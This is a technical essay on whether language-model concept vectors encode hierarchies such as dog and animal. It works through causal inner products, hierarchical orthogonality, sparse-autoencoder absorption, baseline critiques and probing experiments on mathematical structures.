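$$v(\text{corgi}) = v(\text{animal}) + [v(\text{mammal}) - v(\text{animal})] + [v(\text{dog}) - v(\text{mammal})] + [v(\text{corgi}) - v(\text{dog})]$$

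The equation holds for any vectors, since everything except v(corgi) cancels. It becomes a prediction if the steps are perpendicular. If they are also equally long, the cosine depends only on how many steps two concepts share:

| Pair | Steps in each vector | Shared steps | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi and dog | 4 and 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Corgi and mammal | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Corgi and animal | 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
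| Dog and cat | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Dog and eagle | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Similarity should therefore fall with distance in the tree. It should also be higher for a parent and child deep in the tree than for a pair near the top, such as animal and mammal, whose vectors have a cosine of only 0.71.

A contrast set removes only the steps that its texts share with the concept. Subtracting the mean for other mammals cancels the first two steps of the corgi vector and leaves the last two. The cosine between corgi and dog then falls from 0.87 to 0.71, and the cosine between corgi and animal falls to 0.

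Such a tree needs few dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues show that a tree with L levels and b equally spaced children per parent requires at least L + b − 1. For WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings, they calculate a minimum of 38 dimensions, compared with the 768 in a model that relates images to text.

### Choosing an inner product from the meanings of words

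All these cosines use the ordinary dot product, but a change of coordinates can alter them without affecting what the model does. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) look for a better-justified inner product in the last layer.

The model's output depends on the final activation only through its dot products with the rows of the unembedding, as attention scores depend only on dot products between queries and keys. The training loss therefore does not favor one set of angles over another.

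Park and colleagues choose a rule for measuring angles based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. For example, language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once. Their rule, called a causal inner product, makes the vectors of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

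To estimate one, they assume that properties of this kind are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Whitening the unembedding then gives a causal inner product. Suppose the rows for the four words are

$$\text{king} = (0, 0), \quad \text{queen} = (4, 1), \quad \text{roi} = (4, -1), \quad \text{reine} = (8, 0)$$

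The step from male to female is (4, 1) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (4, −1) for both genders. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2.83, four times the second's 0.71. Without adjusting for this difference, the cosine between the steps is 0.88, which would suggest that the two concepts are closely related. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns the steps into (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), which are perpendicular. If the coordinates were correlated, whitening would also remove the correlation.

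A causal inner product also makes the vector that measures a concept the same as the vector that changes it. As in the argument from next-token prediction, the vector from "king" to "queen" measures gender in a final activation. In the new coordinates, adding that same vector to the activation changes the gender of the next word without changing its language.

Whitening is one of a family of choices that the assumption allows. The assumption leaves one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1, acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so. The assumption also concerns the vocabulary, where every word counts once, rather than actual text, where French passages might well mention men more often than English ones do.

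### Why steering towards "animal" should not favour mammals

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so it can't be defined by a list of word pairs the way gender can. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the animal vector by its effect on the next word. Adding the vector to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing any concept that is causally separable from "animal" or the relative odds of subconcepts, such as mammal and bird.

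Suppose the next word is a mammal with probability 0.2, a bird with probability 0.1 and a non-animal word with probability 0.7. Adding the animal vector might multiply the odds of each animal word against each non-animal word by six. The probabilities become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28, and mammals are still twice as likely as birds. If mammals had become three times as likely as birds, the added vector would have been a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

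Adding a vector $v$ changes each token's score by the dot product of $v$ with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The odds between any two animal words stay the same only if all animal words have the same dot product with the animal vector. All other words must share a second, lower value. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the probabilities, so Park and colleagues can shift the rows until this second value is zero.

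The shift also gives the animal direction a natural length, because every animal word now extends equally far along it. That distance becomes the length of the animal vector, which is exactly the part that all animal words share. Before the shift, "animal" was only a direction with no set length, so it made no sense to subtract it from "dog".

Now let the animal vector have length $\alpha$ and the dog vector length $\beta$. Their dot products with the rows are:

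| Tokens | Animal vector | Dog vector | Dog minus animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for dogs | $\alpha^2$ | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2 - \alpha^2$ |
| Words for other animals | $\alpha^2$ | 0 | $-\alpha^2$ |
| All other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof that the difference is perpendicular to the animal vector has three steps:

1. Adding "dog minus animal" changes no odds within any of the three groups. Among animals, it raises the odds of dogs against the rest. Park and colleagues conclude that it is the vector for the contrast between other animals and dogs.
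2. This contrast is a subconcept of "animal", so by definition adding the animal vector must leave it unchanged.
3. Under a causal inner product, the vector that produces a contrast also reads it. The dot product of "animal" with "dog minus animal" therefore measures how much adding "animal" changes the contrast, and it must be zero.

This property, called hierarchical orthogonality, justifies the simple derivation's assumption that the part of a subconcept's vector not shared with its parent is perpendicular to the parent's vector. By the same reasoning, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal", and the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

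The theorem depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. A subconcept's vector is its parent's vector plus another at right angles to it, so it must be longer than the parent's. If both are scaled to length 1, the difference between them is no longer at right angles to the parent. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) points out that for two vectors of equal length with cosine ρ, the cosine between the parent and the difference is $-\sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2}$. With ρ = 0.71, that is −0.38 instead of 0.

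Park and colleagues also expect the vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird to have a substantial cosine because both contain "animal". This fails if the other parts of the two vectors cancel the shared part, which can happen when there are few siblings.

A similar geometry could arise without any requirement about steering. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". In word2vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, the dot product of two vectors roughly reflects how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. In a taxonomy of organisms, the paper's fitted curve for this quantity falls to 29% of its previous value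 with each additional step through the taxonomy.

They prove that such a pattern makes the main directions of variation follow the tree, separating animals from plants first and then, for example, birds from fish. On this account, word co-occurrence could give a model approximately the predicted geometry even if adding its animal vector changed the odds between mammals and birds.

### The theory stops at the last layer

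Like the argument from next-token prediction, both papers by Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer. Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an important open question.

*FishBack* (2026) shows what a theory for earlier layers would have to add. For small changes, a matrix J describes how a change at layer 15 alters the final activation. If a matrix H defines the inner product at the end, the corresponding one at layer 15 is

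$$G = J^\top H J$$

Because the later layers are not linear, J differs from text to text, so two concept vectors could be perpendicular for one text but not for another.

Some of the same researchers now doubt that one fixed inner product is enough even in the last layer. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the distance between two activations should reflect how different their output probabilities are, a difference that depends on which words are already likely. In one example, they used a probe vector to steer Gemma 3 4B from base verbs such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". Simply adding the vector moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

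In a middle layer, the simple additive argument is the basis for expecting the vector for dog to resemble the vector for animal. The theorem makes this resemblance more plausible but does not prove it.

### Why sparse autoencoders merge parent and child

If every dog activation contains the animal vector, training can favor a sparse autoencoder that represents the animal part and the dog-specific part together instead of listing them separately. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "animal" and one for what is specific to dogs. The autoencoder can rebuild it with two dictionary vectors, each at strength 1, or with a single dictionary vector of length 1 that points along the sum, at strength √2.

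Both options rebuild the activation perfectly. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths, which is 2 for the separate vectors and 1.41 for the combined one. If the rest is r times as long as the parent, the penalties are 1 + r and $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, and the second is always smaller.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption. The dictionary still has a vector for "animal", but its strength is zero on dog texts because the dog vector already includes the animal part. A researcher who looked only at the strengths would conclude that the model does not represent dogs as animals.

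In their proof, the combined vector keeps its full length of 1.41, so its strength is 1 and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature, present in 5% of cases, occurred only with another, present in 25%, the autoencoder merged them. By their formula, merging lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. Merging would not work for independent features, since the combined vector would add the parent when it was absent.

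Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in autoencoders for real language models, using spelling as the hierarchy. One dictionary vector for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a vector for that specific word was active instead. The "short" vector's cosine with a probe for the first letter was 0.12, about a fifth of the main vector's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". After they removed that component, the vector no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more often in larger dictionaries and with stronger sparsity.

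Researchers have tried to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder:

- *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary made of nested parts. In a toy model, it kept parent and child separate where an ordinary autoencoder merged them.
- Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small autoencoder to each general concept and run it only when that concept is active. "Corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a vector for "corgi, given dog". This rebuilt activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B better than a standard design did.

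The second result suggests that the additive form is useful in an inner layer too, but the children in a learned hierarchy are not always true subconcepts of their parents. In one example from Muchane and colleagues, "divorce" appears under "marriage", although a divorce is not a kind of marriage. *Tree SAE* (2026) raises a related problem with the common test for parents, in which a vector counts as a parent if it is active whenever the child is. A dictionary vector that is active on nearly every text passes this test for almost any child.

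The penalty can also favour dropping the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, which is different from the one Chanin and colleagues describe. Suppose k subconcepts are present at once, each consisting of the parent vector plus a perpendicular rest of length r, and the penalty is λ for every active dictionary vector. Using k child vectors costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ, plus an error of r²k for the missing rests. The parent alone is cheaper when

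$$\lambda > \frac{r^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With r = 1 and λ = 1.5, the loss on a text about two animals is 3 with child vectors and 3.5 with the parent alone. For five animals, it is 7.5 with child vectors and 6.5 with the parent alone, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by recording only "animal". For one animal, the parent alone never gives a lower loss. So whether a dictionary contains separate vectors for dog and animal depends partly on the penalty and on how many animals the texts mention together.

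### Where the argument can fail

The derivation assumes that the model adds the same animal vector for every animal, and the theorem explicitly requires "cat" to be exactly as much an animal as "dog". People don't treat categories this way, and a model trained on their writing may not either. If the model adds only 0.3 times the animal vector for sea sponges, and the rest of the sponge vector is as long as the full animal vector, the cosine between the sponge and animal vectors is 0.29 instead of 0.71.

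Park and colleagues expect only approximate equality in real models. In Gemma 2B, adding the vector from plant to animal barely changed the odds of mammal words relative to reptile words on average, but the odds for individual word pairs typically changed by a factor of about three.

Typical members can also distort the parent vector. Suppose half of the animal texts are about dogs and the parts specific to other animals cancel out. The average then contains half of the dog-specific part. With r = 1, the cosine with the parent rises to 0.95 for dog and falls to 0.63 for an animal that is rare in the texts. The choice of texts causes this difference, even if the model treats all animals alike.

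Words with several meanings cause a different problem. "Bat" has one row in the unembedding for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If a researcher collects texts by searching for the word and half are about baseball, the resulting vector averages the vectors for the two concepts. When those two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and r = 1, the cosine with the animal vector drops from 0.71 to 0.5. Choosing texts by meaning avoids this problem in the middle layers, where context can separate the two meanings. It doesn't help with the unembedding, and Nava and Wyart left out words with more than one meaning among their candidates.

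Some hierarchies are based on "part of" rather than "is a". Japan, for example, is part of Asia, not a kind of Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a separate linear map for each relation to derive directions such as "part-of:Asia". A linear map can rotate vectors, so there is no reason to expect the vector for Japan to resemble the one for Asia directly. Of the 27 word-pair concepts that Park and colleagues tested in LLaMA-2, only the relation between a thing and its part lacked a clear shared direction.

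A concept can also belong to a parent because of a rule that the text never mentions. The number 49 is a square, but most texts about 49 don't involve that fact, so a model can predict them well without representing it. The additive argument requires the activation to represent the parent, and a logical relation between the concepts doesn't guarantee that. Mathematical structures may be an example, since their definitions determine which structures are kinds of others, and *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports that the vectors for structures and their parents are nearly perpendicular.

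## Whether measured parent and child vectors show what the model knows

If the vector for dog contains the vector for animal, subtracting the animal vector should leave a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues tested this prediction of their theorem on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma 2B and on noun concepts in LLaMA-3 8B, and the measurements agreed with it. Critics found that categories of unrelated words also pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that the model knows how the concepts are related.

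### 957 concepts from WordNet

For every concept in WordNet's hierarchy, Park and colleagues collected all the words at or below it and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The list for "animal" therefore includes the whole list for "mammal". They kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

They worked with the rows of the unembedding after subtracting the mean row and whitening. The simplest vector for a concept is the average m of the rows for its words. The theory also requires every animal word to extend equally far along the animal vector, so they used linear discriminant analysis, which turns the average away from directions in which the concept's own words differ:

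$$\text{direction} \propto C^{-1} m$$

Here C is the covariance of the rows for the concept's words. The vector's length is the average distance that these words extend in its direction. The vector is similar to the plain average, but the words vary less along it.

To check that such vectors exist, the researchers built each one from 70% of a concept's words and measured how far the vectors of the other 30% extend along it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for all others. For most concepts, the held-out words came close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for the held-out words dropped to about 0. The animal vector therefore captures something that animal words have in common, including words not used to build it.

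The cosines between concept vectors also matched the WordNet hierarchy, with parent vectors similar to their children's and sibling vectors, such as those for mammal and bird, similar to each other. The cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, as the theorem predicts. Unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so Park and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly chosen concept in place of the parent, and the cosine was far from 0.

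The result depends on whitening. With only the mean subtracted, the cosines were no longer close to 0. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a causal inner product, but it also means that part of the pattern could come from the whitening itself.

### Nonsense categories pass the same test

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, critics ran the original code on five made-up categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked like those for animals, as did plots of real animal categories in a random, untrained unembedding. An untrained model can't represent dogs as animals, so something other than knowledge must produce the pattern.

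The essay explains it with six tokens, a to f. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular with length 1, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, and

$$\left(a - \frac{a+b+c}{3}\right) \cdot \frac{a+b+c}{3} = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = 0$$

"Lant" therefore satisfies hierarchical orthogonality as a subconcept of "blegg", although neither word means anything.

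The same holds for nested sets of any size. Let p be the average of N perpendicular words of length 1, and c the average of n of them. Only the n shared words contribute to the dot product of the two:

$$c \cdot p = n \times \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{N} = p \cdot p$$

So (c − p) · p is exactly 0. The cosine between c and p is $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is 0.5 for 10 words in a set of 40. The words have nothing in common, and the resemblance between c and p comes entirely from the overlap between the two lists. A researcher who applied the additive formula to this cosine would still conclude that the child consists of its parent plus a perpendicular part 1.73 times as long.

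The random-parent baseline doesn't reveal this. If q is the average of 40 different words, c · q is 0 and

$$\cos(c - q,\ q) = \frac{-1/40}{\sqrt{1/10 + 1/40}\ \sqrt{1/40}} \approx -0.45$$

So meaningless words give 0 for the set that contains them and a value far from 0 for a random set, as the WordNet concepts do.

The steering results have the same weakness. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and barely changed the odds between mammals and reptiles. Word vectors of length 1 that were all perpendicular to each other would produce the same pattern. Each of the N words in a set would have the same dot product with the set's average, 1/N, so adding that average would not change the odds between words in the set. Park and colleagues computed the vectors for this test from the complete word lists and gave no shuffled baseline.

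Whitening can make all the words exactly perpendicular only if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, and Gemma 2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. It still makes them nearly perpendicular on average. Once the rows vary equally in every direction, the squared dot product of one row with the others averages that row's own squared length. If every row has length $\sqrt{d}$, the average squared cosine is

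$$\frac{d}{d \times d} = \frac{1}{d}$$

This is the value for random vectors, and for Gemma 2B it gives a typical cosine of 0.022 whatever the model has learned. The vectors for a few hundred animal words could still be very similar to each other, because pairs of those words are a tiny share of all pairs. Evidence of what the model has learned has to come from those pairs.

Two other parts of the essay matter less here. Under the additive view, two siblings with opposite specific parts can have a cosine of 0. The view therefore allows words for joy to have an average projection of about zero on the sadness vector, although the essay objects that opposites should have a negative one. The essay also shows that random categories form the corners of a regular-looking shape, as Park and colleagues had reported for animal categories. Nearly any small set of vectors does this in high dimensions,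 because a new vector almost never falls inside the shape that the others form.

### Which baselines can tell meaning from overlap

Park and colleagues accept much of this argument in their 2025 paper. In an appendix, they derive the same result for random vectors and nested sets, and their shuffled rows also gave cosines close to 0. They therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosines then stayed close to 0 with the real rows but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled rows.

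Perpendicular word vectors would produce a drop of this size. In the example, the parent keeps 28 of its 40 words and the child keeps 7 of its 10, of which about 4.9 are also in the parent's sample. The dot product c · p is still 1/40, but p · p rises to 1/28, so the cosine between c − p and p becomes −0.16. For a child with half of its parent's words, the cosine would be −0.24.

Real animal words do better because they resemble each other, so it matters less which ones are sampled. If each of the 40 words also contained a common vector half as long as its individual part, the cosine would be −0.06 instead of −0.16.

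The tests therefore differ in what they can detect:

| Measurement | WordNet concepts | Shuffled or perpendicular words | Detects meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out words along the concept vector | near 1 | near 0 | yes |
| Cosine between siblings | positive | near 0 | yes |
| Cosine between parent and child, nested lists | positive | positive | no |
| Rest against parent, nested lists | near 0 | near 0 | no |
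| Rest against a random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 | no |
| Rest against parent, separate samples | near 0 | about −0.2 | yes |

The critics did not test their nonsense categories on separate samples, a test those categories should fail, as shuffled words do. Their objection invalidates the simplest evidence for hierarchical orthogonality, but the results for held-out words and siblings still show that words under the same parent share a component in Gemma's unembedding.

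All of these measurements concern the unembedding, not the activations in earlier layers from which researchers usually build concept vectors.

### Parents and children inside 44 models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured hierarchies at every layer in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They used 25 vision models and 19 language models, with concepts from ImageNet-22K, an image collection whose classes follow WordNet. The vector for a concept was the average over the members of its class. As a control, they replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept:

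| Reference concept | Cosine of child and reference | Cosine of child − reference and reference | Cosine of child − reference and sibling − reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

By the additive formula, the values for parents imply a rest 0.96 times as long as the parent.

A large offset common to all the vectors could also produce a high cosine, so it matters how the researchers centred them. They subtracted each model's mean, kept the 500 directions with the most variation and whitened the result. They added the mean back for some comparisons between models, but the paper does not state outright whether they did so before computing the parent–child cosines. The value of 0.00 for random pairs suggests that they did not, because restoring the mean would make unrelated concepts look similar. If they did not, each concept is contrasted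 with the average over all the concepts, including other animals, which would tend to lower the cosine between dog and animal.

The average of 0.00 between the rest and the parent doesn't show that each rest is perpendicular to its parent. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the rests add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent also add up to zero. For example, if two children are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), their parent is at (2, 0). Subtracting the parent leaves rests of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose cosines with the parent are 0.71 and −0.71. These average 0, although neither rest is perpendicular to the parent. The spread around zero is therefore more informative than the average. Shang and colleagues plotted this spread for four models and found symmetric distributions, slightly narrower in the vision models than in the language models.

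The same arithmetic accounts for the −0.30. If the rests of four siblings are evenly spread and add up to zero, the cosine between any two of them is −0.33. They would therefore point away from each other even without the reason Shang and colleagues suggest, that this helps the model tell siblings apart.

The siblings provide evidence that shared members don't fully explain the resemblance between parent and child vectors, because no single child size fits both measured cosines. If the members' vectors were perpendicular, a parent–child cosine of 0.72 would require a child to have 52% of its parent's members, and two separate siblings can't both have more than half. A cosine of −0.30 between what remains of the sibling vectors after removing the parent vector would require each sibling to have 23%, but then the parent–child cosine would be only 0.48.

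The measurements fit much better if siblings share a component. Treating the averages as if they described one typical family gives a cosine between siblings of

$$\frac{1 - 0.30 \times 0.96^2}{1 + 0.96^2} \approx 0.37$$

The random reference's row allows a rough check. If the vectors for the child, the sibling and an unrelated reference are equally long, the last number in that row should be (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the cosine between the siblings. A value of 0.73 gives ρ = 0.46. Perpendicular members would give 0 in both calculations. The pattern therefore extends beyond the unembedding, and it appeared at every layer.

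### The same pattern from word co-occurrence

The vectors for different kinds of animal can share a component even if the model doesn't have a concept of "animal" that it adds to each one. Nava and Wyart tested whether the tendency of related words to appear near each other is enough to produce a shared component. They constructed artificial word vectors whose dot products depend only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet, using a curve fitted to co-occurrence counts. They then applied Park and colleagues' estimator, with a separate 70% sample for each concept.

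The cosine between the rest and the parent was close to 0 for both the artificial vectors and Gemma's unembedding. Shuffling the parents moved it well away from 0. Nobody built an animal vector into the artificial vectors or required that steering towards "animal" leave the odds of birds and fish unchanged.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take the words "animal", "bird" and "fish", each with length 1. In Nava and Wyart's curve for organisms, each additional step multiplies the dot product by 0.29, so "animal" and "bird" have a dot product of 0.29, and "bird" and "fish", two steps apart, have 0.084. Let the concept vector for animals, A, be the average of all three words, and the one for birds, b, the word "bird" alone. Then

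$$b \cdot A = \frac{1 + 0.29 + 0.084}{3} \approx 0.458, \qquad A \cdot A = \frac{3 + 4 \times 0.29 + 2 \times 0.084}{9} \approx 0.481$$

The cosine between the bird and animal vectors is 0.66, and the cosine between the difference (bird minus animal) and the animal vector is −0.04. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore holds only approximately, as Nava and Wyart also found in their noiseless model. The lists in this example are nested, so their overlap contributes to the result, whereas Nava and Wyart's test used separate samples to limit that effect.

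They also tested their prediction that the main directions of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the leading directions in Gemma's unembedding with those the theory predicts. The two agreed much better than with shuffled labels, with or without whitening. The critics' objection therefore applies less to this finding than to hierarchical orthogonality, which appeared only after whitening.

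The separate-sample test can therefore distinguish real categories from random ones, but it cannot distinguish a hierarchy of concepts from a record of which words occur together. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a model could learn its geometry from co-occurrence and still use the shared component to recognise animals. Nava and Wyart allow that the organisation may be useful, but their theory covers simple word embeddings, not transformer training.

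A model could also store a hierarchy without making parent and child vectors similar. Nava and Wyart cite *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* for evidence that a linear map can predict a general concept's activation from that of a more specific one, which could work even if the two were dissimilar.

### A hierarchy with exact definitions

Mathematics allows a stricter test because definitions settle which concepts include which. Every field is a ring, for example, but not every ring is a field. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied 97 mathematical structures connected by such inclusions. The texts about fields were separate from the texts about rings, so nested lists could not make the two vectors similar.

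Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 texts for each concept. The instructions said not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts named it. A judge model removed texts that didn't use the concept. Gangloff ran the rest through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and took the activation at the last token of each text. He then averaged the activations for each concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts.

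Gangloff measured whether texts about one structure, such as fields, also contain a more general structure, such as rings. The method projects the texts about fields onto the "ring" vector and divides the result by the average projection of texts about rings. A ratio of 1 means that texts about fields score as high on "ring" as texts about rings do, and a ratio of 0 means they score no higher than the average text. Hierarchical orthogonality requires a ratio of 1 whenever one structure includes another.

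The ratio averaged between 0.72 and 0.85 for a direct parent, between 0.52 and 0.59 for a grandparent, and about 0 for unrelated structures. In one model, a parent had a higher ratio than an unrelated structure in 90% of comparisons. Many studies would report on this evidence alone that concept vectors encode the hierarchy.

But unrelated structures are usually far away in the network of definitions, and even relatives that don't include each other may share a topic. Gangloff therefore compared ancestors (parents, grandparents and so on) with structures at the same distance that are neither ancestors nor descendants. For the 7-billion-parameter model at layer 16, the average ratios were:

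| Steps apart | Ancestor | Neither ancestor nor descendant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Across the four models and three layers, the ancestor had the higher ratio in only 49 to 55% of comparisons at equal distance. This percentage is the containment AUC. Chance is 50%, and every confidence interval included it. The averages in the table are higher for ancestors, and the interval for this model and layer was 43 to 66%, so a small effect remains possible, but not a large one. If every ancestor had a ratio near 1, the ancestor would have the higher ratio in nearly every comparison.

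Inclusion should also make the ratio asymmetric. In the additive account, texts about fields contain the whole ring vector, so the ratio is 1, while texts about rings contain only part of the field vector. If the specific part of the field vector is as long as the part it shares with the ring vector, the ratio in that direction is 0.5. The ratio was higher from the narrower structure to the broader one for only 54 to 59% of the 520 pairs, and every interval again included chance. The vectors thus reflected how close two structures are, but not which one includes the other.

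Word counts did as well as the models. Gangloff represented each text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, gave more weight to rare ones and compressed the result to 512 numbers. Vectors built from these numbers showed the same decline with distance and had a containment AUC of 0.50. The decline disappeared once Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that word statistics could predict. The vectors for ring and field may therefore be similar because texts about them share vocabulary.

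The results hardly changed when Wikipedia articles replaced the generated texts, or when texts that named an ancestor were removed. Park and colleagues' estimator did not help either. On a smaller set of structures, the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 when a random concept replaced the parent. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine between child and parent is then about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for a random concept. Whitening may partly explain these low cosines, since it makes the texts nearly perpendicular on average and the text collections do not overlap as the WordNet lists do.

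This result is stronger evidence against the usual way of building concept vectors than against additivity. The derivation took the animal vector from texts about all kinds of animals, so the parts specific to each kind averaged out. A text about rings in general may have a specific part of its own, because it is not a mixture of texts about fields and other kinds of ring. Comparing ring with field is then like comparing two siblings. If the shared part and both specific parts are equally long, the ratio is 0.5 in both directions and the asymmetry vanishes, even though every activation is a sum. A ratio of 0.72 to 0.85 would require the parent's specific part to be about 0.4 to 0.6 times as long as the shared part.

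### The model knows more than its concept vectors

A failure to find inclusion in the vectors could mean that the models don't represent it. Gangloff checked this with objects that belong to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself. For example, the integers under addition form an abelian group, a group in which order doesn't matter. The rearrangements of three objects, called S₃, form a group that isn't abelian, because doing two of them in the opposite order can give a different result. Both examples are close to the topic of abelian groups, so topic alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

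Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements such as "x is a c" and "x is not a c" and trained a linear probe to tell true from false at the last token. Its training data excluded statements about the structure it was tested on. The probe separated these near misses from statements about true members with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts scored 0.20, well below chance.

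The probe might have learned only that some objects belong to many structures. To rule this out, Gangloff replaced each activation with the average activation for statements that had the same object and wording. This kept information about the object but removed information about the structure. The AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43, so the original probe must have used the combination of object and structure.

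The usual concept vectors did poorly on the same question because they measured what a text was about rather than what was true of the object. Texts about S₃ scored significantly higher on the abelian group vector than texts about the integers. S₃ is the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so texts about it tend to discuss whether order matters. The vectors also gave almost the same score to "the integers are a field", which is false, and "the integers are not a field".

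Other differences in means recovered much of the missing information. One, the statement direction, subtracts the average activation for false statements of the form "x is a c" from the average for true ones. Another, the question direction, uses questions such as "Is x a c?" and takes the activation at the name of the object, before the model has read the name of the structure. It subtracts the average for non-members from the average for members. The table gives the AUC for telling members from non-members in the 32-billion-parameter model, with the tested object left out when building these two directions:

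| Activations tested | Usual concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

Whether subtracting averages revealed membership therefore depended on the choice of texts, token and contrast set. But on texts about objects, neither of these directions passed more than two of six pairwise tests like the one between the integers and S₃. In the larger model, the linear probe on statements about those pairs chose correctly in all 72 comparisons.

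### What a high cosine is evidence for

Additivity predicts a high cosine between the dog and animal vectors, but overlapping word lists, shared vocabulary and word co-occurrence would also produce one. A high cosine therefore adds little support for additivity until an experiment rules out these alternatives. Using separate texts for parent and child rules out overlap, and comparisons with word statistics and with equally close concepts outside the parent category help rule out the others. A low cosine would be more informative if the vectors came from enough texts, the parent vector covered many kinds of animal, and the contrast set contained no animals. The additive account would then need the dog-specific part of the vector to be much longer than the part shared with animal, or to point partly against it.

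A cosine alone cannot show that a model knows dogs are animals, because the cosine between "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, while the fact holds in only one. Testing for that knowledge requires a comparison in which order matters, such as Gangloff's near misses. A model can pass such a test even when its parent and child vectors do not show which concept includes the other.

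## Whether adding concept vectors adds the concepts

If additivity also holds for concepts that don't contain each other, the vector for "formal and French" should be about the sum of the vectors for "formal" and "French". This could mean that the activation for a formal French text lies near that sum, which is a claim about representation, or that adding both vectors to the residual stream makes the model write formal French, which is a claim about control. Either can hold without the other. A model may store both concepts as a sum and still write nonsense when the added vectors are too long, or adding the vectors may produce formal French even if the model's own activations never come near their sum.

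### Whether the combination lies near the sum

Whether concept vectors add can depend on how they are computed. Suppose every activation contains a background vector m, so that images or texts about red cubes average m + red + cube. The averages for "red" and "cube" are then m + red and m + cube, and their sum contains m twice. Subtracting the average of a contrast set from each concept's average before adding them avoids this.

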